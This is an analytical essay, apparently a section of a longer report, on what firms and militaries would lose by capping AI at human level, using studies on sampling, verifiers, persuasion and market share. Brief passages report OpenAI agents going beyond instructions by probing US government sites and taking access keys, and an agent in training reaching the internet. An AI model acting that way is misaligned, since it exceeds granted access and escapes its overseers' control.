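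Even if the ceiling is real, it limits only the accuracy of a forecast, and a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot of money to someone who bets on it. Suppose a market prices the event from the Brier example at 0.7, so a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens costs 70 cents. A trader knows that the true probability is 0.8, a difference of only 0.01 in Brier score. If the trader stakes a third of their money on each such bet, the fraction that makes it grow fastest, it typically grows by about 2.6% per bet. Over 100 independent bets, that compounds to about thirteen times the starting sum.

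Something like this seems to have happened on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on real-world events. One founder told the writer of Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months. He doubted he could do it again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. A trader has an edge only while prices are wrong. Once better systems set the prices, an AI held at human level would lose money, because its estimates would differ from the prices mostly when the estimates were mistaken.

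### Persuasion

In experiments, AI has been modestly more persuasive than ordinary people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than people in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without those details, it was about as persuasive as people.

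Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether AI can talk people into acting against their own interests. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, 1,242 people took part in an online quiz that paid for correct answers. Either an Anthropic model or a person who earned a bonus for success tried to steer quiz takers toward right or wrong answers. The quiz takers went along with the model about 68% of the time and with the human persuaders about 60%. The gap was widest for wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers money. But the sums were small, and the human persuaders had no special training.

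Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues compared political messages from GPT-4 with messages from human persuasion experts in an experiment with 4,955 Americans. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as the experts' overall and more persuasive on some issues, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), gives less support for a ceiling on persuasion. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Models trained with ten times as much computation moved opinions by about 1.6 percentage points more, and extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study measured what people said right after a conversation, and persuading someone to hand over their savings or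 change their vote is presumably harder.

A few extra points of persuasion would help most sellers but wouldn't decide whether they succeed, whereas a shift of one or two points can decide a close election. But both campaigns would be trying to persuade the same voters, and a campaign can only use an advantage on people who agree to listen.

### Drug development

Drug development runs into nearly every limit on Amodei's list. AI can speed up choosing a biological target and designing a molecule, but patients still have to take the drug long enough to show whether it works. Insilico Medicine used AI for both early steps with rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, and took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate molecule. In 2025, more than four years after choosing the molecule, it published its first trial of whether the drug helps patients. The trial had only 71 patients,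 who took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo. The drug still needed a much larger trial.

In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-designed drugs had passed the first stage of human trials, which mainly tests safety, a rate well above the usual one. At the second stage, the first serious test of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 passed, which is about average. The numbers are small, but they suggest that AI had become good at designing safe molecules and was no better than people at identifying which biological targets matter.

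A superhuman system might improve most on that second kind of judgement. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If a better system raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, a company would need half as many trial programmes for each approved drug, although each programme would take as long as before. Amodei thinks AI could do much more, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, largely by inventing new tools and methods of measurement. If he is right, a company with capped systems would eventually fall far behind. But its rivals' better drugs would take years to get through trials, so it would have time to anticipate the gap.

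### Ranking the fields

These fields are listed by how much superhuman ability is worth in them, from most to least. The order is less certain in the middle than at the ends.

1. Direct contests with high stakes, such as cyber operations and air combat. A modest lead wins most encounters, and the loser may not get another chance.
2. Mathematics and other research that a computer can check. Failures are cheap, successes last, and AI has already gone well past the human record. AI research that improves AI may belong at the very top, because its results also make the next system more capable.
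3. Trading and betting. Tiny differences in accuracy compound into large profits, but the pool of money is limited and competitors soon close the gap.
4. Drug development and other laboratory science. There is a lot of room to make better choices, but experiments and trials delay the reward by years.
5. Persuasion. AI's measured advantage over trained people is small so far. It matters most in close elections, and this field would move up if training keeps making models more persuasive.
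6. Forecasting as advice. The best people and the best machines are about level, and a slightly more accurate probability seldom changes a decision.
7. Routine office work. Customers pay for work that meets the standard, and a capped system can meet it.

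## Whether speed, copies and search can make up the difference

The owner of a capped system can run it much faster than a person thinks, start thousands of copies, and let each copy attempt a problem many times. If these methods could match superhuman ability, a developer could accept a cap that its competitors did not and lose little. On hard problems, these methods work well only when the system has some chance of producing the right answer and the owner can reliably recognise it.

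### Faster thought and more copies

Speed and copies mainly increase how much work gets done. An insurer with a million claims can split them among a thousand copies and finish in about a thousandth of the time, because no claim has to wait for another. Most projects don't divide so neatly. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the steps nobody can speed up soon take most of the time. By what became known as Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of the work goes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

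1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose thinking takes 90% of the time on a research project, and waiting for experiments takes the other 10%. A system that thinks 100 times as fast finishes the project about 9 times as fast, and even one that thinks infinitely fast would finish only 10 times as fast. The formula also covers division of labour, with s as the number of copies that share the divisible part. It leaves out the time the copies spend coordinating, so it overstates how much large teams speed up the work.

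Greater ability can reduce the time spent on experiments, which faster thinking cannot. If an uncapped rival thinks just as fast but needs half as many experiments because it chooses them better, it finishes about 17 times sooner instead of 9.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. In 1988 John Gustafson observed that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If 100 copies spend 10% of their time waiting for a step that only one of them can do, and the rest on work they all share, they get through 0.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1 times as much as one copy would in the same time. A firm with an endless supply of similar tasks therefore gains far more from copies than a firm trying to finish one project before its rivals do.

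### Repeated attempts

Copies can also all work on the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try has a probability p = 0.001 of succeeding, about 3,000 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success. If p is one in a million, it takes about three million tries. The number needed is roughly 3/p, so it grows without limit as p approaches zero, and if p is zero, no number of tries is enough.

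Repeated attempts can recover much of what language models gain from reinforcement learning, as experiments by Yue and colleagues suggested. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) picked out 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The model without reinforcement learning solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. On problems like these, a capped developer with plenty of computing power could keep up with its rival.

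In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 tries per problem. On a set of real software bugs, where each try was expensive, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one try and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one try. On competition programming problems, Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% with one try and 7.1% with 10,000.

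In the second result, Gemma solved only 7.1% of the problems in 10,000 tries. By the formula, it would have solved about 86% if it had had a 0.02% chance on every problem. Its successes therefore came from a small group of problems, and its chance on most of the others was far lower, perhaps zero. Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 tries. When a model's average success rate is low, there can be many problems it will never solve, however often it tries.

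### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Repeated attempts also produce many wrong answers, so a verifier has to pick out the right one. Suppose a system is right once in 1,000 tries, and its verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 answers, about 100 are right. The verifier accepts those and about 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts don't raise that percentage, because the numbers of right and wrong answers accepted grow in the same proportion.

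The verifier could accept only about one in 19,000 wrong answers if 95% of the answers it accepts are to be right. A stronger system that is right on 20% of its tries would reach 96% with the original verifier. A weaker system therefore needs a better verifier to reach the same accuracy.

Checkers tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a second check helps. If the second check also let through 1% of wrong answers, and the two checks' mistakes were unrelated, only about 10 of the 99,900 wrong answers would pass both, and 91% of accepted answers would be right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) took a majority of nine verdicts, each from a language model picked at random out of eight. On a mathematics test, about 72% of accepted answers were right on average, the same as with one verdict, and the share was lower than with one verdict on 61% of the problems.

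Language models are weak verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If that model checked a system that is right once in 1,000 tries, about one in 400 accepted answers would be right. The survey also cites experiments in which single symbols or stock opening phrases raised one model's average false acceptance rate to 80.6%. A system that makes enough attempts may produce such strings by accident.

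Software tests are better verifiers than language models, though they still miss faults. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used an ordinary set of tests to decide which programs to accept, and a much larger hidden set to check which ones worked. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several of those models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

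Stroebl and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for every faulty program that was accepted. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. Problems that need many attempts are usually hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be faulty. When the penalty for a faulty program was larger than the benefit of a working one, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

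A proof checker does not have this weakness, since it never accepts a wrong proof. It may reject a correct proof or run out of time checking it, but the system can try again. Brown and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion weights, given enough tries, could beat a single attempt by GPT-4o at writing computer-checked proofs.

### Voting, and the game between Kasparov and the World

When no good verifier exists, the copies can choose an answer by majority vote. As with the chess imitators described earlier, this removes scattered mistakes but keeps the ones that most copies share. Brown and colleagues found that a small model got the right answer at least once on 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems with 100 tries, and on 98.44% with 10,000. But the extra tries helped little when the researchers chose the final answer by majority vote or with a network trained to score answers. The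 largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 tries, the model almost always produced the right answer, but these methods usually chose a wrong one.

Voting among copies of one model works poorly because the copies have all learned the same things. Mixing different models has limited benefit too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* estimates correlations of 0.67 to 0.96 between pairs of models on mathematics and programming, so problems that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

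People differ from each other more than copies do, and chess has a few cases of large crowds playing against one much stronger player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, played a game online against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He later wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

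Much of the World Team's strength came from dividing up the search and having a strong player combine the results. Four young players recommended moves, thousands of people shared ideas on a forum, and volunteers checked variations by computer. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, gathered the suggestions and refutations into one constantly updated analysis, and the voters took her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th. On the 10th, she proposed a move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and it put Kasparov under real pressure.

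Analysts later proved by computer that the position after 50 moves was a draw with perfect play. On the 54th move, three of the four advisers recommended moves that would have kept the draw. The voters did not recognise that these moves were better and followed the fourth adviser, Krush, whose choice lost.

Other champions have played similar games. Anatoly Karpov easily beat an internet crowd in 1996, and Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024. The following year, Magnus Carlsen could only draw with a crowd of 143,000 who had five coaches. TarjeiJS notes in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd came within 700 votes of giving away a piece on the fifth move. One draw and three losses is a respectable record for mostly ordinary players, but they had a day or so for each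 move and strong players to guide them. In chess, a side can also earn a draw just by avoiding mistakes, which is the main strength of voting.

### Search in place of training

A game-playing program can make up for weaker training by searching, which means examining the consequences of possible moves before choosing one. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search makes up for a given reduction in training in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks by self-play on boards up to 9 by 9, then varied how many positions they searched per move on the largest board, from 1 to 512.

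Ten times as much computing power in training had about the same effect as 15 times as much search, so a player with a hundredth of its opponent's training would need about 225 times the search to keep up. If that rate held throughout, searching 512 positions instead of 1 would make up for a roughly 200-fold shortfall in training. But each network's gains from search followed an S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off, partly because the strongest players reach perfect play on boards this small.

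On a bigger board, search can fail to help. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several programs scored 0% against KataHex, a specialised Hex program, on a 13-by-13 board, both with and without search.

Jones also found that a Hex player with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two thirds of the games, and noticed that a much simpler game gives the same result. Each player draws one random number per unit of computing power, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. In that game, quantity can fully replace ability, but only because both players draw from the same range. A player who can never draw above 100 will always lose to one who reliably draws 150. The networks in Jones's experiment all learned by self-play and differed mainly in size and length of training,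 so they were closer to players drawing from the same range. A system held at human level could be more like the player who can never draw above 100, if winning takes strategies that no human would come up with.

### Where extra thinking stops helping

Language models can also work on a problem for longer. The most thorough measurements of this come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. The study let leading models use far more tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) than published tests usually allow. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and a run counted as a success if any submission was right.

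| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

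The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because the budget increased only a little, and the models were still improving when it ran out. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 600 times larger barely improved scores. On four of the five tests, when models got no feedback on whether their answers were right, over 90% of runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, long before it had used up its tokens.

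Simple feedback made a large difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told after each one whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it was not told. In practice, that feedback has to come from a verifier, and few fields have one as good as an answer key.

Even with a very large amount of computation, how far a model gets still depends on how capable it is. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with 100 million tokens available, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off after only a few steps, while the newer Mythos Preview levelled off near the end. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on neural networks, describes a general pattern in which extra computation helps little when a model is too weak for the task, most when it is fairly good, and little again once it already solves nearly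 everything. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found similar levelling off in 19 open models and concluded that extra computation cannot solve problems too complex for the model's reasoning.

### Rivals can use the same methods

An uncapped developer can also run its systems fast and in large numbers. If its model succeeds on 10% of tries at a problem, it needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of solving it. A capped model that succeeds on 0.1% of tries needs about 3,000. To have the same chance, the capped developer has to spend about a hundred times as much as its rival, or find a system that costs about a hundredth as much per try.

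Cheaper systems sometimes close part of the gap. At 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues found that five tries with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 29.6% of the software faults in their test for a total of $10.80, while one try with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39. But the owner of the stronger model can make five tries too. Brown and colleagues also found that, within a family of models, the weaker ones tend to need a roughly constant multiple of the stronger ones' attempts to reach the same score, and that multiple stays the same if both sides make ten times as many attempts.

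How much a rival gains from making more attempts depends on the work. Once both sides can solve practically every problem a customer brings, the rival gains little, and the capped developer's only disadvantage is a larger computing bill. In an open-ended contest, the rival uses its extra attempts on moves or problems that the capped system cannot manage.

The evidence on whether large budgets widen the gap is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets and solved harder tasks, and that on FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off soonest. But splitting a fixed budget among ten separate attempts helped newer models less than older ones on all five tests, presumably because newer models already succeeded more often on one long attempt. That would favour a capped developer that relies on many short attempts. The study covered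 only six models, however, and none was capped, so it offers only indirect evidence about how capped systems would compete with uncapped ones.

### When search takes a system past the cap

With good enough search, a capped model may produce results that no human has achieved. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, showed that this can happen with quite a modest model. They worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, there are far too many possible choices to check them all.

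The FunSearch system used a language model that wrote computer code and received no further training. At each step, the model was given two of the best programs found so far and wrote a new one. An evaluator ran the new program, discarded it if it failed or broke the rules, and otherwise scored it by the size of the set it built. To keep the search from settling too early on one idea, the system developed several populations of programs separately and periodically replaced the worst half of the populations with copies of programs from the best.

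After about a million samples, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known set of its kind. It also led to the biggest improvement in 20 years to a related mathematical bound. The results did not depend much on which language model the researchers used, as long as it had been trained on enough code. The exact evaluator and the number of attempts mattered more here than the model's ability.

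Whoever writes a cap has to decide whether it covers only the model or also the search program and evaluator used with it. If it covers only the model, FunSearch is allowed even though it beats the human record. A capped developer could then compete in mathematics, but the cap would no longer keep results within human limits. If the cap covers all three, as a regulator could require by testing whole systems, the developer can't use search to make up for a weaker model in the areas where search works best.

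Search also weakens the argument that an imitator is safe because it does what a person might do. Picking the highest-scoring of a million answers selects for the score, much as reinforcement learning does, and may turn up an answer that a person would produce only once in a million tries. That is harmless in a search for sets of points, but the most effective of a million plans to make money or win an election could be one that hardly any human would carry out.

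### Which fields can rely on them

A capped system can make up the difference most easily in routine office work. It already meets the standard there and the tasks divide easily, so it needs little more than speed and copies. Programming with thorough tests is the next easiest, followed by mathematics with a proof checker. In mathematics, repeated attempts help only on problems the model has some chance of solving, and only if the cap allows systems like FunSearch.

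Speed, copies and search help much less in drug discovery, because the final test of a drug is a clinical trial, which takes years and admits only a few candidates. A company can generate 3,000 ideas for biological targets in an afternoon, but it cannot test them all on patients, so it still depends on the system's judgement of which few to try. Business strategy has the same problem, because a firm usually finds out whether it chose well only after it has committed its money.

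In a direct contest, the opponent responds to each attempt. A trader who places a thousand bets to find one good one loses money on the rest, and a failed attack may warn the defender. Search helps in such contests only if the system can rehearse against a realistic copy of the opponent. If the opponent is an uncapped system, a capped one may have no equally strong system to rehearse against.

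## What a firm loses by selling or using capped systems

A company that sells AI has more to lose from a cap than one that only uses it. An AI developer mainly sells the ability of its system. A law firm or a supermarket sells something else, so a weaker AI hurts it only if its service gets worse or its prices go up.

### How a quality gap becomes a loss of customers

Economists often predict market shares with a logit model. Each buyer compares the sellers on quality and price, and also has personal reasons for preferring one of them, such as an existing contract or a familiar interface. These reasons vary at random from buyer to buyer. With one capped and one uncapped seller, the capped seller's share of the market is

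s = 1 / (1 + e^(g − d)),

where g is the extra value buyers see in the uncapped system, d is the value of the capped seller's discount, and e is about 2.718. The size of one unit of value depends on how widely the personal reasons vary.

If the gap is one unit and both sellers charge the same, the capped seller keeps 1/3.718 of the market, or about 27%. At two units it keeps 12%, and at three units 5%. A discount that buyers value as much as the gap restores an even split. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula for chess ratings, with one unit equal to about 174 rating points, but the Elo formula has no term for price.

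A given lead in ability hurts the capped seller more when buyers' other reasons for choosing vary less. If those reasons varied only half as much, the same gap would count as two units, and the capped seller's share would drop from 27% to 12%. A programmer who can switch models in a minute through one tool will probably be less willing to accept a weaker model than a hospital that has spent a year fitting one system into its records. The capped seller's share also falls with more rivals. Against three uncapped sellers, each one unit ahead, it gets 11% of the market instead of the 25% it would have as an equal.

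Winning customers back with a discount is expensive. Suppose one unit of value is worth $5 per million tokens, both sellers charge $15 per million, and serving them costs $6. With no gap, each seller earns $4.50 for every million tokens the two sell between them. With a gap of one unit and no discount, the capped seller earns $2.42. If it cuts its price to $10, its share returns to half the market, but it makes only $4 per million tokens sold and so earns $2.00. If the rival stays at $15, the capped seller's best price is about $13.50, which brings in a third of the market and earns $2.49, about 45% less than with no gap. Once the gap exceeds 1.8 units, it can't restore an even split without selling at a loss.

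A developer that stops at the cap does avoid the cost of ever larger training runs, so it might survive on profits too small to sustain its rivals. Anthropic has to keep raising tens of billions of dollars for computing power, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information.

The formula also assumes the same gap for every buyer, but real buyers differ. Suppose 70% of buyers have routine work that either system does equally well, while the other 30% have hard problems and see a gap of three units. The capped seller then gets half the buyers with routine work and about 5% of those with hard problems, or 36% of the market. Its share of revenue could be much lower, since buyers with hard problems may be willing to pay far more.

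### What buyers paid for in 2025 and 2026

No leading developer sells a model capped at human level, so the closest evidence comes from models that trail the best ones for other reasons. Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They are usually some months behind.

Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a Chinese profile of Anthropic, puts the company's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $60 billion by September 2026, with about 80% of its income from business contracts. Customers pay a great deal for leading models, but it is harder to say how much of that money depends on being in the lead, because demand for all kinds of AI was rising and Anthropic kept its strongest models off general sale for about four months of that period.

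Demand for the newest models can exceed what a developer can supply. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of its new GPT-6 Astra model had strained its computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Some people were evidently ready to pay $200 for a subscription when cheaper options existed. But the shortage also helps weaker sellers, because customers the leader turns away have to buy from someone else. The logit model leaves this out, so it overstates what a capped seller would lose while computing power is scarce.

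Prices seem to follow quality. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came third on a widely used index of model ability in the summer of 2026, and first among open models. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*. Moonshot's earlier models had sold at a deep discount, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) notes that K3 cost about as much as Anthropic's mid-tier models. This fits the formula, which predicts that a seller with a smaller gap needs a smaller discount. We can't tell from a list price how many people paid it.

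A more capable model does not always attract more users. The US standards agency NIST tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which solved 56.2% of a set of software engineering tasks. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss solved 42.6%, and the original version of DeepSeek R1, another Chinese open model, solved 25.4%. A month after its release, K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss and only 10% as many as R1 at the same age. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company may download a model once and run it for thousands of customers. Even so, gaps this large suggest that publicity, ease of use and running costs can outweigh a moderate lead in ability, and a capped developer could compete on all three.

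### What restraint has cost developers

Some developers have already held back their models. None adopted a cap at human level, but their decisions give some idea of what a firm would lose by adopting one.

Moonshot's case has the best numbers. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that nobody had set out to teach it this skill, which came from security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before releasing the model but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code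 of the attacker's choice.

A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, so removing that material took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. A security firm checking its own software would still notice the difference, because the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The removal also put Moonshot behind DeepSeek, whose rival open model solved 85.7%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

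Outside hacking, the released model remained competitive. It scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A developer can apparently limit one dangerous skill without giving up its main market. But the removal was mild. Capping hacking at the level of an ordinary professional would mean removing much more, perhaps including some of the programming skill that customers pay for.

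OpenAI gave up time rather than a particular skill when it slowed the training of its most advanced models in August 2026 and moved resources to safety work (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the slowdown. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that Astra might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. On 25 September OpenAI announced another pause, the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Five days earlier, an AI agent in training had found a way to reach the internet.

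OpenAI's leaders wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, but gave no figure. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running, according to 北京商报, so the pause hardly affected existing customers. OpenAI lost working time on future models and the computing power already used for the affected training run, which it decided to abandon and replace.

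Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not release them for general sale until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" and that rivals sometimes win customers by pointing out how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

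Anthropic also lost a $200 million Pentagon contract because it insisted on a written promise not to use its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The contract equals about a third of one percent of the annualised revenue that Huxiu reports. The Pentagon's threat to list Anthropic as a danger to its supply chain was a larger risk, because it could have driven away other customers. According to Z Finance, some investors complained that Amodei would not listen to experienced advisers even about threats of this size.

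On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to work such as alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what people intend. The products already on sale did not change. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) says that Anthropic had joined the stock market 11 days before the announcement, after raising a record $81 billion. Investors bought those shares after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown in September, so a reputation for caution didn't stop the company from raising money, though the investors may have expected the caution to be brief.

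After a delay of six weeks, or even four months, a developer can resume from where it stopped. Under a permanent cap, the gap keeps growing. If it grew by one unit of value a year, a capped seller that charged the same as its rival would fall from half the market to about 5% in three years. In the pricing example, discounts would stop being enough before the end of the second year. The cases of restraint so far are therefore evidence that a leading company can withstand a short delay, but little evidence about whether any company could withstand stopping permanently.

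### Companies that use capped systems

A trading firm that uses a capped system has the same problem as a developer that sells one. When two firms compete for the same mispriced asset, the one with the better estimate of its value buys it and the other gets nothing. Companies racing for a patent are in a similar position because only one can own the invention.

In most services, reducing mistakes is worth more than adding abilities beyond human level. Take a tax adviser who charges $500 for a return and pays $20,000 on average for each serious mistake. Reducing the rate of these mistakes from 2% to 1% saves $200 per return, while using a system that can also solve famous mathematics problems saves nothing extra. The adviser's clients want correct returns and someone to hold responsible if they are wrong. If the system works at about the level of a good accountant, another accountant can also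 check its work.

This helps a capped system only if it is as reliable as an uncapped one, and the training that makes models more capable can also make them more reliable. On a set of deliberately difficult questions, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% with Kimi K3 to 8.3% with K3.1 Pro, which had received much more reinforcement learning. Other changes to the training may have contributed. But if uncapped systems keep making fewer mistakes, the tax adviser will want one too, even with little use for its more advanced abilities.

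Liability can work in the other direction. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents searching US government websites went beyond their instructions. One group found access keys for Department of Education data, and another took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A bank whose agent did something similar with a client's records could face a lawsuit. A cap at human level would not rule out such actions, since a person could have done either of them, but it might make them easier to notice because staff could follow what the agent was doing.

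A firm that uses a capped system can be hurt by price competition even where customers see no difference in quality. Suppose that 30% of a firm's costs are for work that AI can do, and that an uncapped system does this work 20% more cheaply. Rivals that use the uncapped system can then cut their total costs by 6%. If they lower their prices accordingly, a consultancy with a 25% profit margin could match them for years, but a supermarket with a 3% margin could not.

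A company that finds its capped system too weak can buy a stronger one within weeks or months, unless the law forbids it. A developer that has stopped advancing its models may have to rebuild a research team and repeat several rounds of training before it has anything competitive to sell.

### Whether competition can spread restraint

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition sometimes rewards caution, which he calls the "Race to the Top." Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and when they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in adopting the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

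Staff moves are consistent with this. Huxiu counts 44 people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and 9 who went the other way. But Anthropic was also one of the fastest-growing companies in history, and people join such companies for many reasons, including the value of the shares. Amodei is also describing his own strategy, and his evidence for how rivals reacted is his own experience. Critics of the company think it talks about safety partly to drive out competitors.

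Amodei acknowledges that competition can also hurt cautious developers, and calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slows down alone has no such assurance. OpenAI's leaders likewise want shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. If customers and recruits rewarded restraint enough to make up for the lost business, Anthropic and OpenAI would have little need for such rules.

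Both views can be right, because some safety practices weaken a product more than others. Publishing a safety method or admitting outside evaluators weakens it little, so a small advantage in hiring may be enough to make rivals copy the practice. A cap on ability weakens it much more. In the logit model, buyers would have to value the developer's caution as much as the ability it gave up, and if the gap grew every year, they would have to value that caution more each time they renewed a contract.

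A capped developer would also lose much of its influence over other developers. Amodei writes that the race to the top, in which companies push each other to adopt better practices, works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for those behind. Researchers who want to work on the most advanced models would have a strong reason to join the capped developer's rivals, and rivals that gain researchers because of the cap would have little reason to adopt it.

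## What an armed force loses by using capped systems

Unlike a firm, an armed force may find out that its capped systems are too weak only after a war has started. But turning a better model into a victory in battle takes many steps. Engineers have to connect the model to sensors and weapons, factories have to build enough of those weapons, and trained people have to get them to the right place. A lead in AI can shrink at every step, and a force with weaker AI can compensate at some of them.

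### How far numbers make up for quality

During the First World War the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how quality trades off against numbers when two forces shoot at each other. Let A and B be the number of units each side has left, and let a and b be the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. Then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

So aA² and bB² fall at the same rate, 2abAB, and the side that starts with the larger value wins. Doubling the quality of every unit doubles a side's strength, but doubling the number of units quadruples it.

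Suppose capped drones are half as effective as a rival's uncapped ones. If each side has 100, the capped force loses all of its drones and the rival has about 71 left. To fight the rival's 100 to a draw, the capped force needs 141 drones, a number that a country with large factories could build.

The equations assume that every drone can find and hit an enemy. If no capped drone can get past the rival's jamming, a is zero, and building more achieves nothing. The equations also assume that each side can bring its whole force into the fight at once, which favours the larger side.

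### Cyber operations

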